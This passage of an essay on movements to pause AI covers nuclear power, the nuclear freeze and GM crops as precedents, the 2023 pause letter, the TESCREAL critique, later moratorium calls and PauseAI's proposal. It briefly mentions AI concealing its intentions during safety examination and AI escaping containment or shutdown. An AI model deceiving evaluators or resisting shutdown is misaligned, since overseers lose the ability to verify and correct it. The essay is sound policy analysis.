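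Nuclear construction costs rose much more slowly in many places than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found this in data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the paper, attributes the American increases to delays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which happened when about a third of the country's reactors were under construction. He makes this argument in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power.

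Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering and her co-authors of choosing their data selectively and of relying on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in a single night. The omission matters here because delay is the main effect that demonstrations and lawsuits can have. If a utility spends evenly during construction and borrows at 10 per cent a year, interest adds about 30 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 120 per cent to one that takes fifteen. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the expense that protesters could have added.

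Protest probably explains most of Germany's closures but only part of the American decline, and nobody has measured how large a part. The Three Mile Island accident would have led to stricter rules even without a protest movement. Utilities were also poorly managed and faced high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis. The American case suggests that a movement can have a large effect by slowing each project, without winning a ban.

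### Would an AI pause outlast its reasons?

Grace had included nuclear power in her list of valuable technologies that societies held back. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about pausing AI, and Barnett, who had argued against joining the artists, used the same history as a warning. He thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. He described three ways this could happen:

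- governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning
- they could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did in 2011
- they could leave AI legal but regulate it so heavily that nobody builds it, as he thought the United States had done with reactors

Barnett thought governments would extend a temporary pause by default. If developers had to prove that a new system was safe, they might never manage it, because a major worry is that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. A long pause would also create an overhang of unused computing power, which would make governments more reluctant to end it. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, could also take over the campaign and keep the restrictions in place.

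He was careful to include moratoria that ended. Biologists suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in 1974 and soon resumed them. In 2014 the United States paused funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it later lifted the pause. In both cases a fairly small group of scientists and officials controlled the decision, and no mass movement had formed to defend the pause. Germany had such a movement, and a party that had grown out of it sat in parliament. This suggests a trade-off for pause campaigners, because the allies who could make a pause politically possible could also make it difficult to lift.

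Barnett also objected that a pause would be hard to enforce. Computing has become cheaper so quickly that even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress could cancel the effect. He concluded that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. Another participant answered that governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before creating one. If that is right, the enforcement problem makes a permanent pause less likely, which partly answers Barnett's first worry. Barnett acknowledged that his point could be read as an argument that such a pause is infeasible rather than dangerous, but he thought either should discourage people from asking for it.

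The usual reply to the nuclear comparison is that reactors never threatened to kill everyone. By official estimates, the worst accidents killed thousands at most, so excessive caution could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. A small chance of extinction changes that calculation. If the world's reactors had carried a one-in-4,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected death toll would have been two million, about as many lives as Kharecha and Hansen estimate nuclear power saved. Many supporters of a pause think the risk from superintelligence is hundreds of times higher than one in 4,000.

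Delay could also do more harm with AI than with nuclear power. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it would lose, counting only people now alive. Most pause campaigners would expect a year of safety research to reduce the risk by far more, or would doubt that superintelligence would save everyone so quickly. But the difference between AI and nuclear power does not by itself show that a pause is worthwhile.

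The reply also assumes that fear of AI is better founded than fear of reactors was. Opponents of nuclear power also believed they were preventing catastrophe, and some of their concerns were reasonable. A civilian nuclear programme can help a country make weapons, a danger Kharecha and Hansen left out because they saw no meaningful way to quantify it. The history of nuclear power shows that a large movement can remain certain after the evidence has turned against it, though that history cannot settle how dangerous superintelligence is.

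### The nuclear weapons freeze

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) presents the other precedent, the nuclear freeze, as a model for opponents of AI. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She thought that most people avoided campaigns against particular weapons because these involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up, and that everyone could understand a halt on both sides.

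Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War, and other local activists put the idea to voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts that year. It won 59 per cent of the vote, in districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up. Similar proposals later went before about a third of the American electorate, and voters approved them almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, in what was then the largest protest in American history.

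Reagan's officials unintentionally helped the campaign. One said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years and that everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". According to Lovely, those who joined together in response included pacifists, retired admirals, film stars, labour unions and conservatives who wanted a balanced budget. The historian Henry Maar, whom Lovely cites, considers religious groups the most important supporters and calls the Catholic bishops the movement's "moral backbone".

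Each group in the freeze alliance could keep its own reasons. An admiral who thought the existing arsenal was large enough did not have to pretend to be a pacifist, and the bishops did not have to care about the deficit. The Baptists and bootleggers had also kept their own reasons, but the freeze's supporters had little to hide and appeared on the same platforms. The demand also limited what the alliance could do. Many members disliked nuclear power, but the freeze would not have restricted it.

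The campaign's effect on arms control remains in dispute. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution weakened by amendments, then voted later that month to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Reagan carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever adopted Forsberg's proposal.

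Yet Reagan changed his tone, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of missiles. Some historians, such as Lawrence Wittner, give the freeze and its European counterparts much of the credit, because these movements made hostility to arms control politically damaging. Others think that Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 was decisive, or that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons. Some also see Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, which became an obstacle in later negotiations, as partly an attempt to take the initiative away from the movement. The movement probably helped create the demand for a treaty, but it is harder to credit it with the treaty itself.

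Lovely argues for copying the anti-nuclear movement mainly because of how it organised. A simple demand opened up a debate that technical experts had dominated, and the campaigners used public education to reach well beyond the left. But Lovely describes the enemy as a project "to replace us with machines", which includes replacing people at work. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction could both join a campaign against that project, but they might want quite different laws.

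### Genetically modified crops

European opposition to genetically modified crops is a useful third case because it began with small protests and ended in a halt. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this history to assess whether protests could bring about an American pause on AI. Its findings come from 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians.

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped turn people against genetically modified crops, although neither had any logical connection to them. Environmental, consumer and religious groups campaigned alongside farmers. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients, several governments imposed national bans, and the European Union approved no new modified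 crops from 1999 to 2002. Approvals later resumed, but by 2018 European farmers were growing modified crops on less than 100,000 hectares a year, compared with over 70 million in the United States.

This looks much like Barnett's second route, in which a temporary halt becomes a lasting one. It also partly answers the fear that an alliance against one technology will go on to attack related ones. Similar genetic methods had much more public support in medicine, where patients could see the benefit. If people judge AI in the same way, narrow medical AI might survive a popular campaign against general models. It would also be harder to turn people against chatbots that many of them use every day than against crops that offered shoppers almost nothing.

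*Go Mobilize* advises AI campaigners to seek allies among artists and to emphasise injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise the public. The advice may be tactically sound, but researchers who campaign mainly because of such an argument would find it hard to follow. If something like mad cow disease turned the public against AI, these researchers would have to decide whether to correct people who had joined them for a mistaken reason.

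The study also found that AI protesters had few allies among politicians and would therefore struggle to win a pause soon. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a related study of other protest movements, thought it was too easy to learn the wrong lessons from genetically modified crops and nuclear power. The commenter said that none of the opponents those movements faced was prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments did not see the technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness.

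### Features that carry over to AI

A pause campaign can copy the freeze's most useful feature, a specific demand that applied to both sides. Forsberg named the activities that had to stop and left existing weapons where they were, much as a pause would leave today's models in use. An agreement that bound China as well as the United States would also answer the complaint that slowing down means losing a race. If the text clearly exempts narrow AI, opponents of all AI can support the campaign without getting more than it asks for. The campaign has less control once legislators start to amend the text, as happened with the House resolution.

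The timeline is less encouraging. The freeze campaign grew from a four-page manifesto to a million marchers in just over two years, but the missile treaty took another five. An AI agreement would also be harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, and warheads were not commercial products, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover private companies and research that leaves few visible traces.

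AI campaigners can learn from the anti-nuclear movement how restrictions gain defenders. The four companies that owned Germany's nuclear plants opposed the phase-out, but they had less reason to fight it because they also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors had closed. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that operating profits rose by 17 per cent at lignite plants and 64 per cent at hard coal plants. After a pause on AI, companies with the best existing models might no longer have to spend billions on replacing them, and workers whose jobs the next models would have threatened would have good reason to defend the law.

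Opponents of nuclear power also left no agreed test for deciding when reactors were safe enough. Campaigners for a pause could write such a test into the law, or give the law an expiry date that legislators must vote to extend. An expiry date would reassure people who share Barnett's concern but worry those who expect superintelligence to be fatal, because the law could lapse before anyone knew how to make it safe.

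## The 2023 pause letter and the TESCREAL critique

Pacifists and admirals supported the nuclear freeze for different reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, tried to build a similar coalition with an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Tens of thousands of people signed it. But four researchers who had been among the first to warn about large language models refused, and one of them later co-wrote the TESCREAL critique, the best-known case against trusting the people behind such campaigns.

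### The demand for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023, and FLI published "Pause Giant AI Experiments" about two weeks later. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit those rules.

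Few companies could afford to train anything larger than GPT-4, so the pause would barely have affected the rest of the industry. FLI stated that the pause did not mean a halt to AI development in general. The letter ended with the hope of a long "AI summer", in which people would enjoy the systems they already had.

The signatories disagreed about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, worried about losing control of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought language models were overrated and therefore unsafe to rely on. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely. Some signatures were forged. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions one from Xi Jinping, and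 FLI had to start verifying signatories.

No laboratory paused. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, an article about FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, concludes that the 2023 letter did not change the industry's pace. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had incorporated an AI company, xAI, the same month the letter came out.

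### Why the "Stochastic Parrots" authors refused

FLI had cited 12 pieces of research in support of the letter, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a language model strings together likely words without understanding them. They warned that making models ever larger would use a great deal of energy, reproduce the prejudices in the training text and fool readers into thinking that a mind had written the output. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and Google pushed both out in the dispute over the paper, although it described Gebru's departure as a resignation.

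These four had objected to the race to build larger models more than two years before FLI did, so they looked like natural allies. But on 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the cited researchers did not want to be associated with the letter. The four published a joint reply the same day through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

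They objected partly to where the letter came from. Axbom (2023), who urged others to read the reply, quoted a passage calling FLI a longtermist organisation. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important ethical considerations. The four linked it to a vision of enhanced posthumans who settle space and create trillions of digital people. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that other critics also saw longtermism behind the campaign and traced its roots to the eugenics movement.

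Their second reason was that present harms should come first. According to the summary at the top of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI are already happening and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. The four were concerned about badly paid data labellers, writing and pictures taken without permission, and floods of synthetic text. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-made media, but thought that talk of imaginary digital minds overshadowed them.

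They also accused FLI of repeating the companies' advertising. A warning that a chatbot may soon outsmart humanity makes the chatbot sound impressive and encourages people to blame the machine for executives' decisions.

This last charge does not fit the March letter well. OpenAI had the most to lose from a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. The charge better fits the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed that statement, which did not commit them to any action. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that many people would express such concerns in private. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the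 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

The charge of hype also looks weaker now, since frontier models have become far more capable than the four expected in 2023. But given the evidence as they saw it, they were right not to sign, because signing would have meant endorsing a description of AI they believed was false. Habryka saw the same problem for safety researchers who wanted to march with illustrators.

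### The seven ideologies

Gebru then fully developed the objection to longtermism with Émile Torres, a philosopher who was once a transhumanist and longtermist. Their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it with the question of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual work, became a dominant goal of the field. Gebru and Torres argued that profit explains this only in part and that seven overlapping ideologies explain the rest.

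| Ideology | Main idea | Prominent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence should expand without limit, into space and new kinds of mind | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Machines smarter than people will arrive fairly soon and transform everything | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
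| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, especially about large risks | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Shaping the distant future is a leading moral priority | Toby Ord |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument about eugenics. Eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and many governments sterilised people by force. From the later twentieth century, a second wave hoped to do it through genetic technology and parents' own choices. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this tradition. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism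 or shared members with it. Gebru and Torres argue that they also inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that the resulting AI systems harm the same groups that eugenicists despised.

Their most important claim for a pause campaign is that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to build it quickly want the same thing, though they look like opponents. In their account, both groups expect superintelligence to decide the fate of the universe and hope it will lead to an abundant posthuman future. The two groups disagree about how likely the first attempt is to kill everyone.

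If so, a pause delays a project that the pause's supporters still want to finish, and an ethics researcher who joins the campaign would be helping them finish it more carefully. FLI had proposed that laboratories and independent experts write the safety rules together, and a critic could expect many of those experts to come from the same circle as the laboratories' founders. Some conservatives are now similarly suspicious of the same people and accuse them of being transhumanists.

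Gebru and Torres ended with advice that many pause campaigners could accept. They argued that researchers should drop AGI and build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test those but cannot test a system that is supposed to do everything. Grace had wanted to keep narrow AI for medicine and give up superintelligence, at least for now. Laws based on the two positions would look much the same, and the disagreement would matter only when someone proposed lifting them.

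### Testing the critique

Gebru and Torres made claims about history, who belongs to which movement, and what people want today. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

The link through Huxley is real, and some of the old concerns survived. In the 2002 paper that proposed differential technological development, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among possible existential risks. He thought genetic engineering would make the problem irrelevant long before it mattered. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s.

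But an idea's origins do not show what it means now. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were leading eugenicists, yet researchers still calculate correlations. Transhumanism also has left-wing roots. The sociologist James Hughes, who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh made this point in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They argued that the acronym lumps together people with opposed politics, much as a conspiracy theory does, and that the left should not abandon its tradition of hoping for liberation through technology.

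Torres answered some of this in an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius, who had edited a transhumanist magazine, published as *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023). Torres agreed that transhumanists vary a great deal, called Hughes's influence minor beside Bostrom's, and explained that the term was meant to capture the movements' worst and now most influential aspects. That makes the claim easier to defend but limits it to selected people. Torres also did not oppose all genetic intervention, and thought that using it to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible in some circumstances.

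The overlap in membership among founders is plain from the history of the Extropians list. Torres added that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had attended transhumanist conferences, and that his co-founder Shane Legg had received money from the Singularity Institute. Globaia, a site that maps the paper's argument, cautions that not everyone linked to one of the seven ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The overlap is also weaker among newer recruits. Bengio spent decades on neural networks without any visible connection to the Extropians, and began to warn about extinction in 2023 because the systems had improved faster than he expected.

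In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties support voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and would be right to see one political system behind their quarrels. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should settle the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label helps outsiders follow the conversation, but objects that Torres treats shared premises as shared beliefs.

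Torres's main evidence that these ideas are dangerous is a calculation by Bostrom, which Sirius also quotes. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, which puts 10^50 lives at stake in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20, then saves 10^30 lives. Bostrom valued this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is less than his own figures imply. Anyone who acted on such calculations could justify sacrificing almost anybody alive today.

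Brennan replies that hardly anyone in AI safety reasons from probabilities like these. Most people in the field think superintelligence is likely within decades and that the risk is large. A 10 per cent risk to the eight billion people now alive means 800 million expected deaths, without counting any digital people. So worrying about AI does not require longtermism, and Brennan concludes that the two sides mostly disagree about facts.

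This is right about worry, but less obviously right about a long pause. On Bostrom's 2026 calculation, people who count only the living and expect superintelligence to extend their lives by many centuries should accept a high risk to get it. Those who expect that and still want a long pause are probably thinking about future generations, as Torres suspects. People who doubt they would live that long have a simpler choice, because they would be risking their lives for much less. Gebru and Torres are among the doubters, so if they came to believe that the risk of extinction was serious, they would have a stronger selfish reason to support a pause than Bostrom does.

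People who feared AI helped to build the companies that now race to develop it, and this is more damaging evidence about motives than anything to do with eugenics. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. They hoped that careful people could steer the technology better if they reached the frontier first. An ethics researcher can distrust the campaign on this record alone. But most of those who now demand a halt, including Yudkowsky, regard that strategy as a disaster, so the record is a good reason to ask potential allies what they would do if a pause succeeded.

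Brennan also argued that Torres's own position is extreme. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and in an earlier article proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan suspected that Torres might not mean this literally, but argued that the harm would be enormous if they did. Only half of children used to reach the age of 15, and 96 per cent do now, largely because of technology and economic growth. Premature babies and people on ventilators depend on machines. Torres also criticised Yudkowsky for backing a treaty that could be enforced with military strikes, but Brennan could not see how Torres's own moratorium would be enforced without a similar threat.

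The alliance therefore also looks suspect to people in AI safety who like technology. Torres fears helping people who want to build a posthuman future, and Brennan fears what Torres's programme would do to hospitals. Torres did tell Sirius that the critique concerns the race to AGI and not AI in general, which would leave room for medical software.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

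The ethics researchers' practical objection can be tested. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West, then its managing director, argued that long-term and hypothetical risks draw attention away from regulation and enforcement needed immediately. If she was right, every success for the pause campaign would set back the ethics researchers' cause to some degree.

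Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, looked for this effect in the public with three online survey experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. All participants then rated their concern about various risks.

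Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about present harms. Participants in every group were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Experiments of this size can usually detect a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation, so any distraction the headlines caused was probably small.

That seems to settle the question for ordinary readers, at least over the few minutes of a survey. It does not settle it for the ministers, journalists and funders Myers West had in mind, because their time is limited and legislating on two problems is harder than worrying about both. When Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with an agenda focused on frontier models, more than 100 unions and civil society groups complained in an open letter that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting. In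 this case the focus on frontier models did draw attention away from existing harms, though the organisers could have invited people concerned with each.

Legislation suggests less competition between work on present harms and work on extinction risk. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The same month he signed more than a dozen AI laws on subjects such as deepfakes and digital replicas of actors, and the frontier bill does not seem to have held them up.

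### Civil society's own campaigns, 2025 and 2026

Critics of the pause letter built their own coalition. In July 2025, just before Donald Trump published a plan to speed up American AI, AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. Members included DAIR, the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, Friends of the Earth and Stop Gen AI. FLI, PauseAI and ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, were not on the list.

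The members asked for good jobs, clean energy, online safety for children and an end to the technology companies' monopolies. They wanted teachers, health workers and affected communities to decide where AI is used and whether some kinds should be used at all. A halt to training larger models would give them little of this, because a hospital could still replace staff with the software it already has. They did not oppose all AI. Cathy Kennedy, president of the union National Nurses United, supported AI that helps nurses care for patients but opposed employers' use of it to cut labour costs.

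The campaigners celebrated when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an "AI moratorium" that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. "Moratorium" could therefore refer to a halt on AI regulation as well as a halt on AI itself.

The two camps soon overlapped. Ekō, the Economic Security Project and the American Federation of Teachers, all members of the People's AI Action Plan, also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose other supporters include FLI, PauseAI and ControlAI.

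Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* contained a disputed figure on water use, led another project, the AI Resist List. This public database, released in May 2026, lists groups around the world, such as an association of data labellers in Kenya, that oppose the power of the largest AI companies. Marion Meyers, who worked on it, told Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) that resistance is "not necessarily about refusing AI altogether". Meyers, an AI researcher, had turned to technology policy and AI safety out of concern about the harm that the systems she was building did to the environment and workers.

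In the same article, Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, answered the charge of hype. She pointed to AI in defence, where a malfunction could already have severe consequences, and worried that people who lose their jobs to AI would also lose political influence. The second concern is close to what Gebru and her co-authors had meant by concentrated power.

By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a pause, and the old critics had to decide whether this was more hype. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group in the People's AI Action Plan, responded with a press release titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, dismissed the executives as self-interested but accepted that they were building something dangerous. Greer argued that unregulated AI threatens human rights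 "if not humanity itself", but also wanted laws that would not undermine open-source models or entrench the biggest companies. A cap on frontier training could have both effects, so the group might oppose a cap even though it accepts the danger.

Other groups accepted the warnings but favoured a different remedy. APC's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, published on 2 October, presents an open letter from some 80 organisations and experts who wanted the companies' concerns to reinforce attention to long-documented harms, not displace it. They preferred several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator, an arrangement close to what many pause campaigners want. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared this letter with three others, including one that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. Pielemeier,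 whose organisation co-led the October letter, found similar worries about speed and oversight in all four letters, but relatively few people had signed more than one.

The call closest to the 2023 demand came on 29 September 2026, when more than 60 civil society organisations and experts asked for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. The Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). It signed alongside members of IFEX, an international network of free expression organisations. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks how companies affect human rights, circulated the call as *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories described their fields as digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice,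 education, environmental justice and civil liberties. They did not list AI safety, though a safety group could still be among them.

Their reasons drew on both sides of the 2023 dispute. They wrote that experts warn of an existential threat, and listed fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth as harms AI is already causing. Because they attributed the extinction claim to experts, a sceptical group could sign without vouching for it. They also treated the companies' warnings as "a significant admission", whereas in 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had taken such warnings for advertising.

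The moratorium would go much further than a six-month pause on training, covering the development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI. The signatories defined frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. This definition has no technical threshold like "more powerful than GPT-4", so a regulator could read it as covering chatbots that people use every day.

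They set five conditions for lifting it:

- independent certification of advanced models before release, including proof that operators can contain them and shut them down
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- a duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm, backed by criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it
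- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

The first and fourth conditions are close to what AI safety researchers have wanted for years. The third has little to do with extinction, and governments could take decades to agree on it. A safety researcher who considered a new system proven safe would still have to wait for that agreement, which is a version of Barnett's fear that a pause would continue after the reasons for it had gone. The fifth would matter most to anyone who supports a pause in order to keep narrow medical AI, because the details of those controls could determine whether such software reaches patients.

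## PauseAI: a pro-technology self-image and open membership

PauseAI was founded to demand a moratorium, unlike the civil society groups that called for one in September 2026 after years of work on other subjects. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 and chose a name that echoed FLI's open letter of that March. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and FLI is now its largest single funder. It remains small. In mid-2026 its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, claimed in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it had thousands of supporters and an organised presence in more than 15 countries, all on less than $600,000 since 2023.

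PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had spent a decade organising effective altruists. She thought AI safety researchers were wrong to assume that the public would misunderstand the danger or push for the wrong things. Both groups admit anyone who wants a pause, whatever their reason.

### What the proposal would stop

In PauseAI's *FAQ*, the group denies that it wants to ban all AI. It would stop only the development of the largest general-purpose systems, and it expects almost all existing AI and most future models to stay legal. The detailed proposal from PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty among all members of the United Nations. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee that it was safe. A system would count as more powerful if it passed any one of three limits:

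- 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets
- 10^25 calculations during training
- the abilities of GPT-4, judging by what the new system could be expected to do

Narrow AI, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would approve releases and large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, proposed a "Compute Pause Button" to cut off the computing power that dangerous training needs.

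Will Petillo, who welcomes new members to PauseAI, explained to Haimes (2025) in a podcast interview why the group focuses on training. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so only a few would have to obey a pause. Each new model also makes many products possible, and each product has effects that nobody can foresee, so he thought it easier to act at the training stage than to deal with the effects one at a time. Petillo acknowledged that a pause would also delay the good effects.

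The limits have quickly gone out of date. PauseAI (2025) no longer compares models with GPT-4 and instead uses a score of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which is about what GPT-4 scored. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was below both of the other limits but scored about 88 per cent, and much smaller models have since passed 86 per cent. A rule meant to cover the most capable systems of 2023 would now stop companies from training replacements for fairly ordinary chatbots. Inspectors would need a definite number, but Petillo told Haimes that PauseAI had to stay somewhat vague because any fixed limit might go out of date.

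The exemption for narrow AI also has gaps. PauseAI suggests requiring the agency's approval to train models above perhaps a billion parameters, and does not limit this to general models. ESM-2, a model for analysing proteins that Meta researchers built in 2022, has up to 15 billion parameters, so biologists would need permission to train its successors. PauseAI also wants to ban training on copyrighted material, arguing that this would help with copyright, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. The ban has no exemption for narrow AI and is almost exactly the policy that Barnett warned against in 2022.

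PauseAI expects that people will one day be able to train a superintelligence on a home computer. It asks governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as they ban illegal pornography, and limiting improvements in hardware, including chip design and quantum computing. The inclusion of quantum computing might surprise someone who joined because PauseAI likes technology, but the reasoning is consistent, since a ban has to reach further into ordinary technology as training gets cheaper. A pause of several decades would therefore restrict much more than a pause of five years.

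How long the pause would last is also unclear. In its charter, PauseAI (2026) says it does not want to stop AI development permanently. Under the proposal, however, development would never resume if aligning superintelligence turned out to be impossible. In an essay for PauseAI's newsletter, Elmore and Felix De Simone, who is PauseAI US's organising director, reject the view that development should resume as soon as researchers are confident that superintelligence will not kill everyone. They think society might also need plans for mass unemployment, trustworthy institutions to oversee the technology, and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum.

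Elmore and De Simone present all this as a better kind of progress, and compare a pause to the care passengers expect from aircraft makers. They credit technology with freeing people from lives many would now find unbearable. Their conditions would reassure a union member who fears that a safe superintelligence would still take everyone's job. For people who share Bostrom's worry about deaths during the delay, a global referendum is a much harder requirement to accept than a proof of safety.

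### Techno-optimists with an open door

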